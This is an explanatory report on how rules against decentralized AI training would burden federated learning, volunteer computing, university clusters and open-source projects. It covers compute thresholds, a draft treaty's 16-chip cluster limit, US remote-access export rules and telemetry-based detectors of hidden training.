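# How rules against decentralized AI training would affect federated learning, volunteer computing, university clusters and open-source projects

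## Why rules against decentralized training reach other users

Decentralized training means training one AI model on machines in many places, owned by many parties, with little or no central control. Most large models are still trained in big data centres, and most enacted or proposed rules for large models assume this will continue. Researchers who doubt that assumption have suggested further rules that would monitor what chips compute, control the chips themselves, or hold members of a network liable for what the network produces. Many groups besides AI companies also link machines. Phone makers improve their keyboards by combining small updates from many handsets, hospitals train shared models without exchanging patient records, volunteers lend their home computers to science, universities run clusters, and open-source developers pool graphics cards over the internet. Some of these groups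 use nearly the same algorithm that worries regulators.

### What the rules measure

Regulators who want to single out the most capable models usually go by the amount of arithmetic in the training run. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The standard estimate for a language model is

C = 6ND

where C is the total training FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). The six is a rule of thumb: about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by this formula means some 15.6 trillion tokens. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP,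 roughly 300,000 times less.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating compute instead of data or algorithms: outsiders can detect training because it needs facilities that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and operations can be counted. The first reason depends heavily on training being concentrated in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use. A single site drawing that much power is hard to hide from satellites or grid operators.

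Developers build large sites because in ordinary training the chips must share results after every step, which works well only over very fast cables. In low-communication training, machines train separately for many steps and only occasionally combine their results. The chips can then sit far apart, and a rule that relies on spotting large sites starts to miss some training. It also becomes easier to split one regulated activity into parts that each fall below a reporting limit. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports a simulation in which training above the legal thresholds appears feasible at sites below every proposed reporting limit, though the simulation extrapolates from much smaller published runs. Some developers want training to spread beyond large sites. *Decentralised AI Training and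 Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents its training method as a direct attack on the compute bottleneck, intended to let networks of smaller actors build capable models.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both research compute governance, think the alarm about decentralized training is overdone. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres for frontier training, even if they spread it over many sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already record what their customers use, and sharing those records would expose a customer who split a run between providers.

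How much the rules affect other users depends largely on who is right in this disagreement. If Heim and Pilz are right, the regulator needs the purchase records of a dozen firms plus some cloud logs, and has no reason to contact a hospital. If Rahman is right, the regulator has to look at small clusters, which are what universities and hospitals have. The Transformer article's argument against alarm rests partly on the premise that small sites would need huge amounts of new fibre between them. Low-communication methods weaken that premise, and the article warns that reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges between chips, could change that conclusion.

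### The shared loop

Federated learning trains a shared model where the data sit and sends model updates, not the data, to a coordinator. The term comes from a Google team, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who had phones in mind. What people type includes passwords and private messages, and the team wanted to learn from it without collecting it. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds:

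1. The server picks a random fraction of the participating devices and sends each one the current model.
2. Each device trains its copy on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each device sends the changed model back. The data stay on the device.
4. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to devices with more data.
5. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round begins.

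If device k holds n_k of the n training examples in the round and returns the model w_k, the new model is the sum over all devices of (n_k / n) × w_k. For example, if three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their weights in the sum are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they return 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 for one parameter, its new value is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.4. The server does the same for every other parameter.

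The average of two neural networks can be far worse than either. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, using separate sets of 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random values, but it beat both of them on the full training set when they started from the same values. In federated averaging, the networks have the same starting values because every round begins from one shared model.

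Because of the extra local work, the team's method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than one that synchronises after every step. For phones, this matters more than computing speed, because the team expected them to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less and to take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi.

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, wanted to train language models on several "islands" of chips with poor connections between them. One round goes like this:

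1. Each of k workers, a worker here being a whole group of chips, receives the current shared model.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps. H was 500 in the main experiment.
3. Each worker sends out the difference between the model it received and the model it ended with.
4. The system averages the k differences.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses that average to update the shared model, which goes back to all the workers.

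Steps 3 to 5 differ only slightly from federated averaging. If θ is the old shared model and θ_i is worker i's trained copy, the average difference is the mean of (θ − θ_i), which equals θ minus the mean of the θ_i. If the outer optimizer simply subtracts this from θ, the result is the mean of the θ_i, which is federated averaging with equal weights. Douillard and colleagues note this equivalence and call DiLoCo a variant of federated averaging.

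DiLoCo does not use the plain version, because it performed poorly. Its outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the direction of earlier updates into the next one. A DiLoCo worker also keeps the internal state of its local optimizer from one round to the next, a difference that *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) singles out as important. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) likewise traces the ideas behind DiLoCo to federated learning.

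With these changes, the method worked well at small scale. Douillard and colleagues took a partly trained model of 150 million parameters and trained it for 128 more rounds on eight workers. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02. Conventional training with the same compute and data reached a slightly worse 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication.

A phone keyboard model and a language model spread over several clusters can be trained with the same loop, in which each machine trains locally and sends an update, and the updates are averaged into a new shared model. The machines differ, and so do the reasons for using the loop, since federated learning is for data that can't move and DiLoCo is for slow connections. A legal definition based only on the loop, such as "separate machines that train a common model and periodically exchange updates", would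 cover both. To exclude the keyboard, the drafter has to add a criterion that isn't part of the loop, such as the total FLOP, the kind of chip or the size of the model.

### Distributed or decentralized

Drafters also have to decide whose control matters. Kryś and colleagues complain that policy discussions confuse distributed training with decentralized training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community supplies the machines and no central entity coordinates them. The Transformer article, for example, uses "decentralized" for what large companies do between their own data centres.

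The distinction between a company that trains across several sites and a network that strangers can join without approval is useful for AI developers. A regulator can contact the company, but the network may have no one to hold accountable and perhaps no way for anyone to stop the training run.

Federated learning fits neither definition well. Millions of people own the phones, which suggests decentralized training, but one company runs the server, which suggests distributed training. Kryś and colleagues also classify training runs on a grid, by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations. The grid puts a hospital consortium in the same category as INTELLECT-1, a language model that contributors on several continents trained over the internet. Their written definition excludes the consortium from that category because it has a coordinator. But a law that followed the written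 definition strictly would cover almost nobody, because, as they note, no training protocol had become fully decentralized by mid-2025. A drafter who wants to cover the existing projects will therefore be tempted to use the number of parties instead, which would also cover the hospitals.

### Three families of countermeasure

Workload monitoring means identifying what kind of job a chip is running. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a version for AI companies. Each company would record every workload in a database, including its GPU-hours, type (such as research or serving customers), user, chip and model. It would then publish totals so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in AI development. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is too easy to game, but argue that stricter audits could hold the error to about 6%.

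That proposal is not aimed at universities, but it would cause them difficulty if a regulator, worried about splitting, required such logs from every sizeable cluster. A university computing centre runs code written by hundreds of researchers, so it may not know what each job is for, as an AI company would. Measuring electricity use would not help much either. Ansari notes that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics, which are both common in academic and volunteer computing.

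Hardware controls act on the chip. The best-developed proposal is location verification, which Ansari describes from a design by Brass and Aarne. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows down the position. Brass and Aarne estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost under $1 million over several years. Their estimate excludes any losses to the chips' owners.

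A stricter proposal would slow the links between chips outside a pre-approved group, which would limit people's ability to build a cluster at all. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training while still permitting legitimate high-performance computing, so any claim that such a limit would spare scientists is a guess.

Network liability, the third family, is the least worked out. The nearest concrete proposal, a forum post titled *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would make anyone who runs a model on their own hardware responsible for what it does, under both criminal and civil law. A person running an open model at home would be as responsible as Google. The post deals only with running models. If the principle were extended to training, it would be unclear whether a volunteer who contributed a thousandth of the computation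 would be responsible for the finished model or whether only the coordinator would be, and that uncertainty would give volunteers a good reason to stop contributing.

### How heavy the burden might be

Rahman is unusual in rating how much each countermeasure would burden people who are not doing distributed training. Rahman also rates how well each measure would work against private evaders and against states.

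| Measure | Burden on bystanders | Effect on private evaders | Effect on states | Recommended by Rahman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | Extreme | High | Low | No |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Medium | Very low | Very low | No |
| Chip registry with location verification | Low | High | Medium | Yes |
| Memory threshold for clusters | Low | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Low | Medium | Medium | Yes |
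| Whistleblower programmes | Very low | High | Low | Yes |

These ratings are one author's judgements, not measurements. Some are easy to accept, since a bandwidth cap low enough to hamper training would slow the connection of every household in the country, and a whistleblower programme places no burden on people with nothing to report. The "low" ratings in the middle are harder to assess. Rahman argues that research workstations with four to eight graphics processors, single large servers and rendering farms would all fall below the memory threshold. That list does not include shared university clusters, and a draft treaty that Rahman wants to tighten would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be registered (one H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations per second).

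A single word per measure also hides what kind of burden it is. Four kinds come up again and again:

- Filings: registrations, declarations, job logs, and the staff hours that go into them.
- Money: fees, audits, new hardware, or a delay that outlasts a research grant.
- Lost privacy: a record of who ran what, and where. This weighs most on federated learning, whose whole purpose is to keep information from travelling.
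- Lost participants: volunteers, hospitals or contributors who leave because taking part has become a nuisance or a legal risk.

A chip registry might cost its users almost no money but considerably reduce their privacy. Liability could drive away a project's volunteers without requiring any filings. The evidence for such burdens also varies, since people may have observed them under an existing rule, calculated them from a proposal's text, or only predicted them. For rules on decentralized training, nearly all the burdens are calculated or predicted, because hardly any of these rules exist yet.

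### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must evaluate the model's safety and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reports, forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and carries penalties of up to $1 million. US Executive Order 14110 was rescinded in January 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, names two more state transparency laws, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

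The EU and California thresholds are far above the amount of compute these users have. A single H100 running continuously at full speed would need about 320 years to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and ten times as long to reach California's 10^26. The largest published DiLoCo-type run that Rahman knew of in May 2026, an open project, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. According to Ansari, the existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Neither threshold requires a hospital or a volunteer to let anyone monitor a chip.

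Below the 10^25 line, the AI Act still places lighter duties on all general-purpose models, and an open-source project or a university that builds one could have to meet them. Keeping the model in-house may not help. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains that the Act may cover models that their makers never release to the public. A keyboard model that only guesses the next word, or a hospital model that only reads scans, is hard to describe as general-purpose. The United States also already restricts sales of advanced chips to certain countries, whatever the buyer plans to use them for.

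A US federal safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP is still only a proposal. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 that it would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that large laboratories could absorb more easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the objection and puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks's prediction is plausible for a well-funded start-up, but the open project with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP would have to use about twenty times as much compute before the threshold applied to it.

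## A draft treaty's 16-chip limit and the university clusters it would cover

The thresholds in force are too high to affect university machine rooms. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would monitor training runs starting at a thousandth of the EU's threshold, and would also limit clusters. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and checks how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is ready to agree to this, and they call many of their numbers best guesses. Rahman describes the draft as the most restrictive compute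 proposal in the literature, so it shows roughly the worst that universities might face. No government has adopted it, so its burdens can only be calculated or predicted.

### How the limit works

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 FLOP (the monitored threshold) and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors could follow their progress. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. The limit for further training of a model that predates the treaty would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

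Inspectors can't count the operations on a machine they don't know about. Scher and colleagues therefore added a limit on cluster size, chosen so that an undeclared cluster would be too slow to break the ban in a reasonable time. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate they reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the banned size of 10^24 FLOP in two years. Scher and colleagues accept that someone with 16 undeclared chips could exceed the monitored threshold undetected.

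Anything larger is a "covered chip cluster". A cluster qualifies if its combined speed exceeds that of 16 H100s (15,824 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision), or if its accelerator memory, the memory attached to the AI chips, exceeds the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s have. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
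- The connections between the separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

A server with eight H100s has half the permitted speed and half the permitted memory, so a university could keep one without declaring it. Two such servers have exactly 16 chips and would still be exempt, because the limit applies only above 16. Three would exceed it, and Scher and colleagues give three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. Their definition doesn't require any cable between the servers. If three professors each bought such a server with their own grant and put it in the same basement, the servers would be a covered cluster even if the professors had never run a job together.

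Putting the servers in different buildings might not exempt them. Three servers with a 10-gigabit link between each pair have 30 gigabits per second in total, which is above the bandwidth limit. The condition about shared workloads has no minimum speed, so a common job queue could meet it. Read literally, that condition could also cover volunteer networks spread over thousands of homes. A university that already had a covered cluster couldn't break it up either, because the draft forbids governments to disperse chips to get below the limit.

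The memory limit matters most to owners of older chips. Nvidia's A100 has about a third of the H100's speed, but its larger version has just as much memory. A university could keep 50 of these chips undeclared if only speed counted, but the memory limit reduces that to 16. The table gives the smallest number of chips that would exceed the limit, calculated from the specifications Rahman lists.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed if only speed counted | Chips needed with the memory limit |
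|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 80 GB | 51 | 17 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 |
| GH200 | 144 GB | 17 | 9 |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack | 192 GB | 8 | 7 |

The bottom row is relevant to universities buying hardware now. It covers Blackwell, the generation after the H100. A single server with eight Blackwell chips would exceed both the speed limit and the memory limit, so the rule of thumb that one eight-GPU server is exempt works for the H100 but will no longer apply as universities upgrade to Blackwell.

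The limit could also fall. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revision, and the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. One reason to lower it comes from Rahman's simulation, in which two sites with 16 H100s each, costing about $1.6 million, could together pass 10^24 FLOP within roughly two years. Better algorithms would be another reason. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability drops threefold each year. If the treaty failed to stop that trend, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year to keep the same degree of control, and owners would then have to declare even a single eight-GPU H100 server.

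Scher and colleagues also list "every supercomputer" as an example. They see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they apply the limit to any chips that could be set up to train or run AI. The treaty would therefore cover a university machine that has been used only for climate simulations.

### What a university would have to do

Suppose a university runs a shared cluster of twelve eight-GPU H100 servers, 96 chips in all. That is six times the limit. The treaty would bind governments, but they could meet many of their obligations only by passing the work on to the owners of the chips:

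- **Declaration:** Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, the cluster has to be in a facility that the government has declared. A register lists the location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips, and the government updates it at least every 90 days.
- **Transfers:** The government gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip to a new owner or site. The technical body has to approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it.
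- **Disposal:** A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission.
- **Separation:** Governments try to keep AI chips away from other computer hardware.
- **Monitoring:** Inspectors continuously verify, on site, what the chips are doing.

The register would take little work, because an inventory of 96 chips fits in a short spreadsheet and a university that manages its equipment properly already has most of the information.

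Repairs would be more of a nuisance. Rahman reports that Meta had about one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours while training Llama 3.1-405B. At that rate, a 96-chip cluster in constant use, which would run for about 841,000 GPU-hours a year, would have about 17 failures annually. Some of those would not involve the chips, so 17 is a high estimate of how often the rules on broken chips would apply. Each time, the university would have to keep the dead chip on its register and arrange its supervised destruction or, if the chip was under warranty, presumably give two weeks' notice before returning it to the manufacturer. Staff could no longer strip old servers for spare parts.

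Separating AI chips from other hardware could be expensive for a campus computing centre, where graphics processors often share a room, a network and storage with ordinary servers. But this is the least strict of the duties. Scher and colleagues write that separation would make verification easier but is not essential, and that the inconvenience might outweigh the benefit.

Continuous monitoring would be the heaviest requirement. Scher and colleagues list methods that include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices that could switch chips off remotely. The operator might also have to declare what each job does, and the technical body could rerun some jobs to check the declarations. University computing centres often don't know what their users' jobs are for, so they would have to ask the users and would have few ways to check the answers.

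The technical body could also cap the speed of the chips or of the links between them to prevent forbidden training. Physics and chemistry simulations that spread one problem over many chips also need fast links, so a cap on link speed could slow them down. If the technical body decided that no method could verify a cluster well enough, the owner would have to switch off the AI hardware.

The draft would treat clusters differently depending on how likely they were to be used for AI and how sensitive they were for national security. Scher and colleagues have military and intelligence sites in mind for the second criterion, so a university cluster would rarely count as sensitive. It would look fairly risky on the first, because AI researchers probably use it. But few universities would face short-notice "challenge" inspections, since the draft allows at most 20 of those per country per year.

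### Approval for larger training runs

The 96-chip cluster could reach the monitored threshold in about 29 hours, under the same speed assumptions that Scher and colleagues apply to 16 chips. That is about 2,800 GPU-hours, the unit computing centres use to ration time. By the formula C = 6ND, training a model with 7 billion parameters would cross the threshold at about 240 billion tokens.

Before such a run, the university would have to submit all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give access to all the training data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques from an approved list. The list might mean some paperwork for a company training a standard model, but it would be much more restrictive for a university group testing a new technique. The group could test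 the technique only below 10^22 FLOP until the technical body added it to the list. Techniques that look good in small models sometimes fail in larger ones, and finding this out is a normal part of the research.

A group could also cross the threshold without training any large model. Scher and colleagues count "large-scale hyperparameter searches" as training runs. In such a search, a researcher trains many versions of a model with different settings to see which works best. Training one version with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so 84 versions take just over 10^22. If the technical body added them up, a doctoral student comparing settings would need the approval of two governments. The draft doesn't define "large-scale", so whether the student needs approval depends on how the technical body interprets the term.

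The technical body could relieve some of this by approving whole categories of work in advance, such as medical technology. Where it didn't, the main problem would probably be delay. A group can try several variants of a 29-hour run in a week, but not if inspectors have to travel to the campus before each one.

### Who the limit spares

Scher and colleagues defend the limit largely on the grounds that it would affect few private individuals. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit, and home internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits per second. This is a good argument about hobbyists, but it doesn't apply to universities, which buy equipment at that price and connect it with fast cables.

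For smaller clusters, Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could move the chips to a larger data centre, where the owners could go on using them over the internet, as customers of cloud companies already do. They don't consider this "overly onerous", and for many users they are right. The university would still own the chips, and a chemist who sends jobs to the cluster from an office wouldn't notice whether it was downstairs or in another city.

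Moving the machines would affect other users. Researchers who study the hardware, for example by changing the network or measuring the cooling, need physical access to it. Some research data must stay on campus under the agreements that cover them. Somebody would also have to pay for the move and for space in the new data centre, while the university's own machine room stood partly empty. The 120-day deadline could be hard to meet because, as Scher and colleagues note, the receiving data centres might first need to expand. It isn't clear what a university would compute on in the meantime.

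These burdens might be temporary. Scher and colleagues want governments to bring the chips together because current chips aren't secure enough for remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that suitable security features would take two to five years to develop. Universities might then be able to keep monitored chips on campus. Scher and colleagues also discuss a staged start, with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Universities would come late in this sequence and could see how the process had worked for others. But they point out that a slower start gives states more time to hide chips.

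Rahman, who works at the same institute, is more optimistic still about the memory limit. Rahman criticised the cluster definition for counting only speed and recommended the 1,280-gigabyte limit that the text now contains. Rahman's paper gives the limit as 4,000 gigabytes at one point, but that is the memory of the 50-chip A100 sites that the limit is meant to catch. Rahman argues that the limit "imposes minimal collateral burden" because workstations, single servers and rendering farms stay below it.

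The rest of the definition makes those examples less reassuring. Rahman considers each workstation or server separately, but the treaty's limit applies to the total in one place. Five workstations with four 80-gigabyte chips each have 1,600 gigabytes, which is over the limit, and a computer science building could easily have that many workstations. The rendering farms are exempt only because Rahman counts high-bandwidth memory, an expensive kind used mainly on data-centre chips. Scher and colleagues write "accelerator memory" without saying which kind, so under their wording 27 graphics cards with 48 gigabytes each would also be over the limit.

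Rahman calculates that the memory limit would force someone secretly training a model of a given quality to use about five times as many sites, and would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP run by about 50%. But it would also require universities with 17 to 50 A100s to register and accept monitoring, even though their clusters are slower than 16 H100s. Whether "minimal" is a fair description depends on how many such universities there are, which Rahman doesn't estimate.

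Enforcement would probably also be uneven. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and clusters below 100 to be "quite difficult". University clusters are an exception because universities advertise their machines to attract researchers and publish papers describing them. A government looking for small clusters would find the universities first, while its real targets would take more care to stay hidden.

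### Restrictions on research

The treaty could still apply to a university with no covered cluster, because the treaty would restrict research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues want to restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on more efficient AI chips, and on distributed or decentralized training that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. An international office would classify each kind of restricted work as either "controlled", meaning that governments would monitor it, or prohibited. Governments would have to stop their citizens from doing prohibited research. The treaty would also ban assisting or sharing that research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it.

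Research on federated learning is hard to classify under the draft. The draft permits and encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, so a team that uses federated learning to train a tumour detector would probably be allowed to continue. But a team that halves the communication needed for federated averaging has improved a general method, of which DiLoCo is a variant. Neither the team nor the office that classifies its work would know how the improvement performs in models thousands of times larger than any the team has trained, so neither could tell whether it would help someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

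Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research, but they argue that limits on compute can't last without such restrictions. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and monitoring data centres will no longer be enough. They hope for negligible damage outside AI but accept that the restrictions may have to be somewhat broad within it.

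That leaves university AI departments in a difficult position. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and authorities could track where those researchers worked. Organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research might have to accept resident auditors. Scher and colleagues think the people with the relevant skills probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. They also put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, so a graduate student at one of them could reasonably wonder whether the authorities would count them among the people with those skills. Some students would presumably choose a different topic to be safe.

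### Clusters and remote access under American rules

The United States has tried to regulate clusters and remote computing with much higher limits.

| Rule | Limit | Equivalent in H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | 16 | Proposal |
| Cluster reporting under Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second | About 101,000 | Order rescinded in January 2025 |
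| Rule on remote access to chips | 12,000,000 units of total processing performance | About 758 | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Executive Order 14110 applied from October 2023, and in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement its reporting requirements. The order's cluster limit was about a thousand times the size of the 96-chip example, so universities had no practical reason to worry about it. But the threshold for training runs was much lower in biology. According to Rahman, developers had to report ordinary runs only above 10^26 FLOP, but the threshold was 10^23 FLOP if they trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Ninety-six H100s could reach that in about 12 days, so a university biology group with a large allocation could have reached the threshold on a campus cluster. Reporting also meant disclosing the group's cybersecurity and risk management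 practices.

Also in 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have done most of the paperwork. The rule would have affected a university as a customer if it rented computing through a foreign campus, and possibly as a provider if the department had decided that lending a cluster to colleagues abroad counted as a cloud service.

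The rule on remote access is the only one of these that currently applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, now requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips abroad if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later starts supplying such companies on that scale also needs a licence. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

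"Large" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. One H100 has 15,824 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. The 96-chip cluster has about an eighth of that and couldn't exceed the limit even if it served only Chinese companies. Several clusters together might exceed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bureau adds up "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Some of that describes a national research network in which universities pool their machines. To exceed the limit, the network would still have to supply more than 758 H100s' worth of computing to companies from the listed countries, which is improbable for academic work.

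The larger change for universities may be having to ask who their users are. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that the export rules did not cover supplying computing power through a grid or a cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Universities have long shared machines through grids, and for 17 years they could rely on that advice when a colleague abroad wanted an account. Now the bureau expects data centres to check their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. Even a centre far below the limit needs some record of its users to show that it is below the limit.

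It is also unclear whether a Chinese university counts, because the bureau refers in some passages to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries and in others to an "entity", which could include a university. The answer would matter to a European computing centre with a large joint project in Beijing.

The same rule creates a more immediate problem for universities in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to those countries, because the bureau thinks that buyers there are more likely to pass them on. The requirement depends on the destination, regardless of how much computing the buyer supplies to China. The bureau exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files reports, but the University of São Paulo wouldn't qualify. Its supplier would need a licence for a new cluster unless an older exception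 in the export rules applied. Applying for a licence would probably mean extra paperwork and a delay of unknown length, which could be serious for a research group that has to spend its grant by a fixed date.

The bureau excludes one kind of use, commercial recommender systems, from the 12,000,000 limit because it considers them less of a threat to national security. These systems choose what an online shop or a social network shows its customers. Universities could ask for similar treatment of academic research by commenting on the rule, which the bureau allows until 19 January 2027.

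## Detectors that tell AI training from other computing

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have to find out what the chips in a university cluster were doing, and the university often couldn't tell them. Several researchers have tried to solve this by inferring the type of job from a chip's power draw, memory use, temperature and data traffic, without looking at the code or the data. In tests, the best detectors are right about 97 or 98% of the time. But a university may run far more ordinary jobs than suspicious ones, so an error rate of a few per cent could still produce thousands of false alarms, and even a correct alarm wouldn't mean that anyone had broken a rule.

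### Why training looks different

Running a finished model, called inference, uses only forward passes, in which the chip takes in text and calculates a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and an optimizer update, which makes the changes. Because of the backward pass, training needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. The optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, and the chip's power draw dips briefly during it.

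A chip in training repeats this sequence thousands of times, so its power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. In a large cluster, the chips also pause together to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models these pauses as a drop of about 30% in power draw roughly once a second. Power draw during inference is less regular because requests arrive at random times and the mix of requests on the chip keeps changing.

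Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector from nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report. They cover power, temperature, memory use, how busy the chip and its memory are, their clock speeds, and the data that the chip sends to and receives from the rest of the computer. The detector works like this:

1. Software takes the nine readings once a second and cuts them into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long.
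2. It calculates 166 statistics for each window, such as the average power draw, how fast memory use is growing and whether the power draw repeats at regular intervals.
3. A random forest, which is a set of 400 decision trees that vote, compares these statistics with labelled examples and estimates the probability that the chip is training.
4. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

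The patterns over time matter because other computing can use a chip as heavily as training does. Rahman and Tajdari ran AI models in 286 configurations that involved no training, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range they had measured for training.

### Which jobs the researchers tested

The data came from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip of the Blackwell generation.

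| Type of job | Runs |
|---|---|
| AI training | 867 |
| AI inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video | 36 |
| Idle chip | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

The detector correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows. It caught 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other windows as training (its false-alarm rate). These figures apply to individual windows, not whole jobs.

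About half of the training runs were disguised. When Rahman and Tajdari used only undisguised jobs, the detector made no mistakes on new runs. The false alarms therefore probably come from training the detector to catch disguised runs. A regulator who expects cheating would want a detector trained this way, and honest users would face the false alarms.

The detector's accuracy also depends on which chips it was trained on. Versions trained on data from a single consumer card were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips, no better than chance. Versions trained on one type of data-centre chip were more than 90% accurate on other types. When Rahman and Tajdari pooled data from eight chip models and tested the detector on a ninth, it was at least 99% accurate. They argue that a regulator would always use pooled data, so the poor results from single cards don't matter in practice. That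 is reasonable for Nvidia chips released since 2020, the only kind they tested, but some university clusters contain older chips or chips from other makers.

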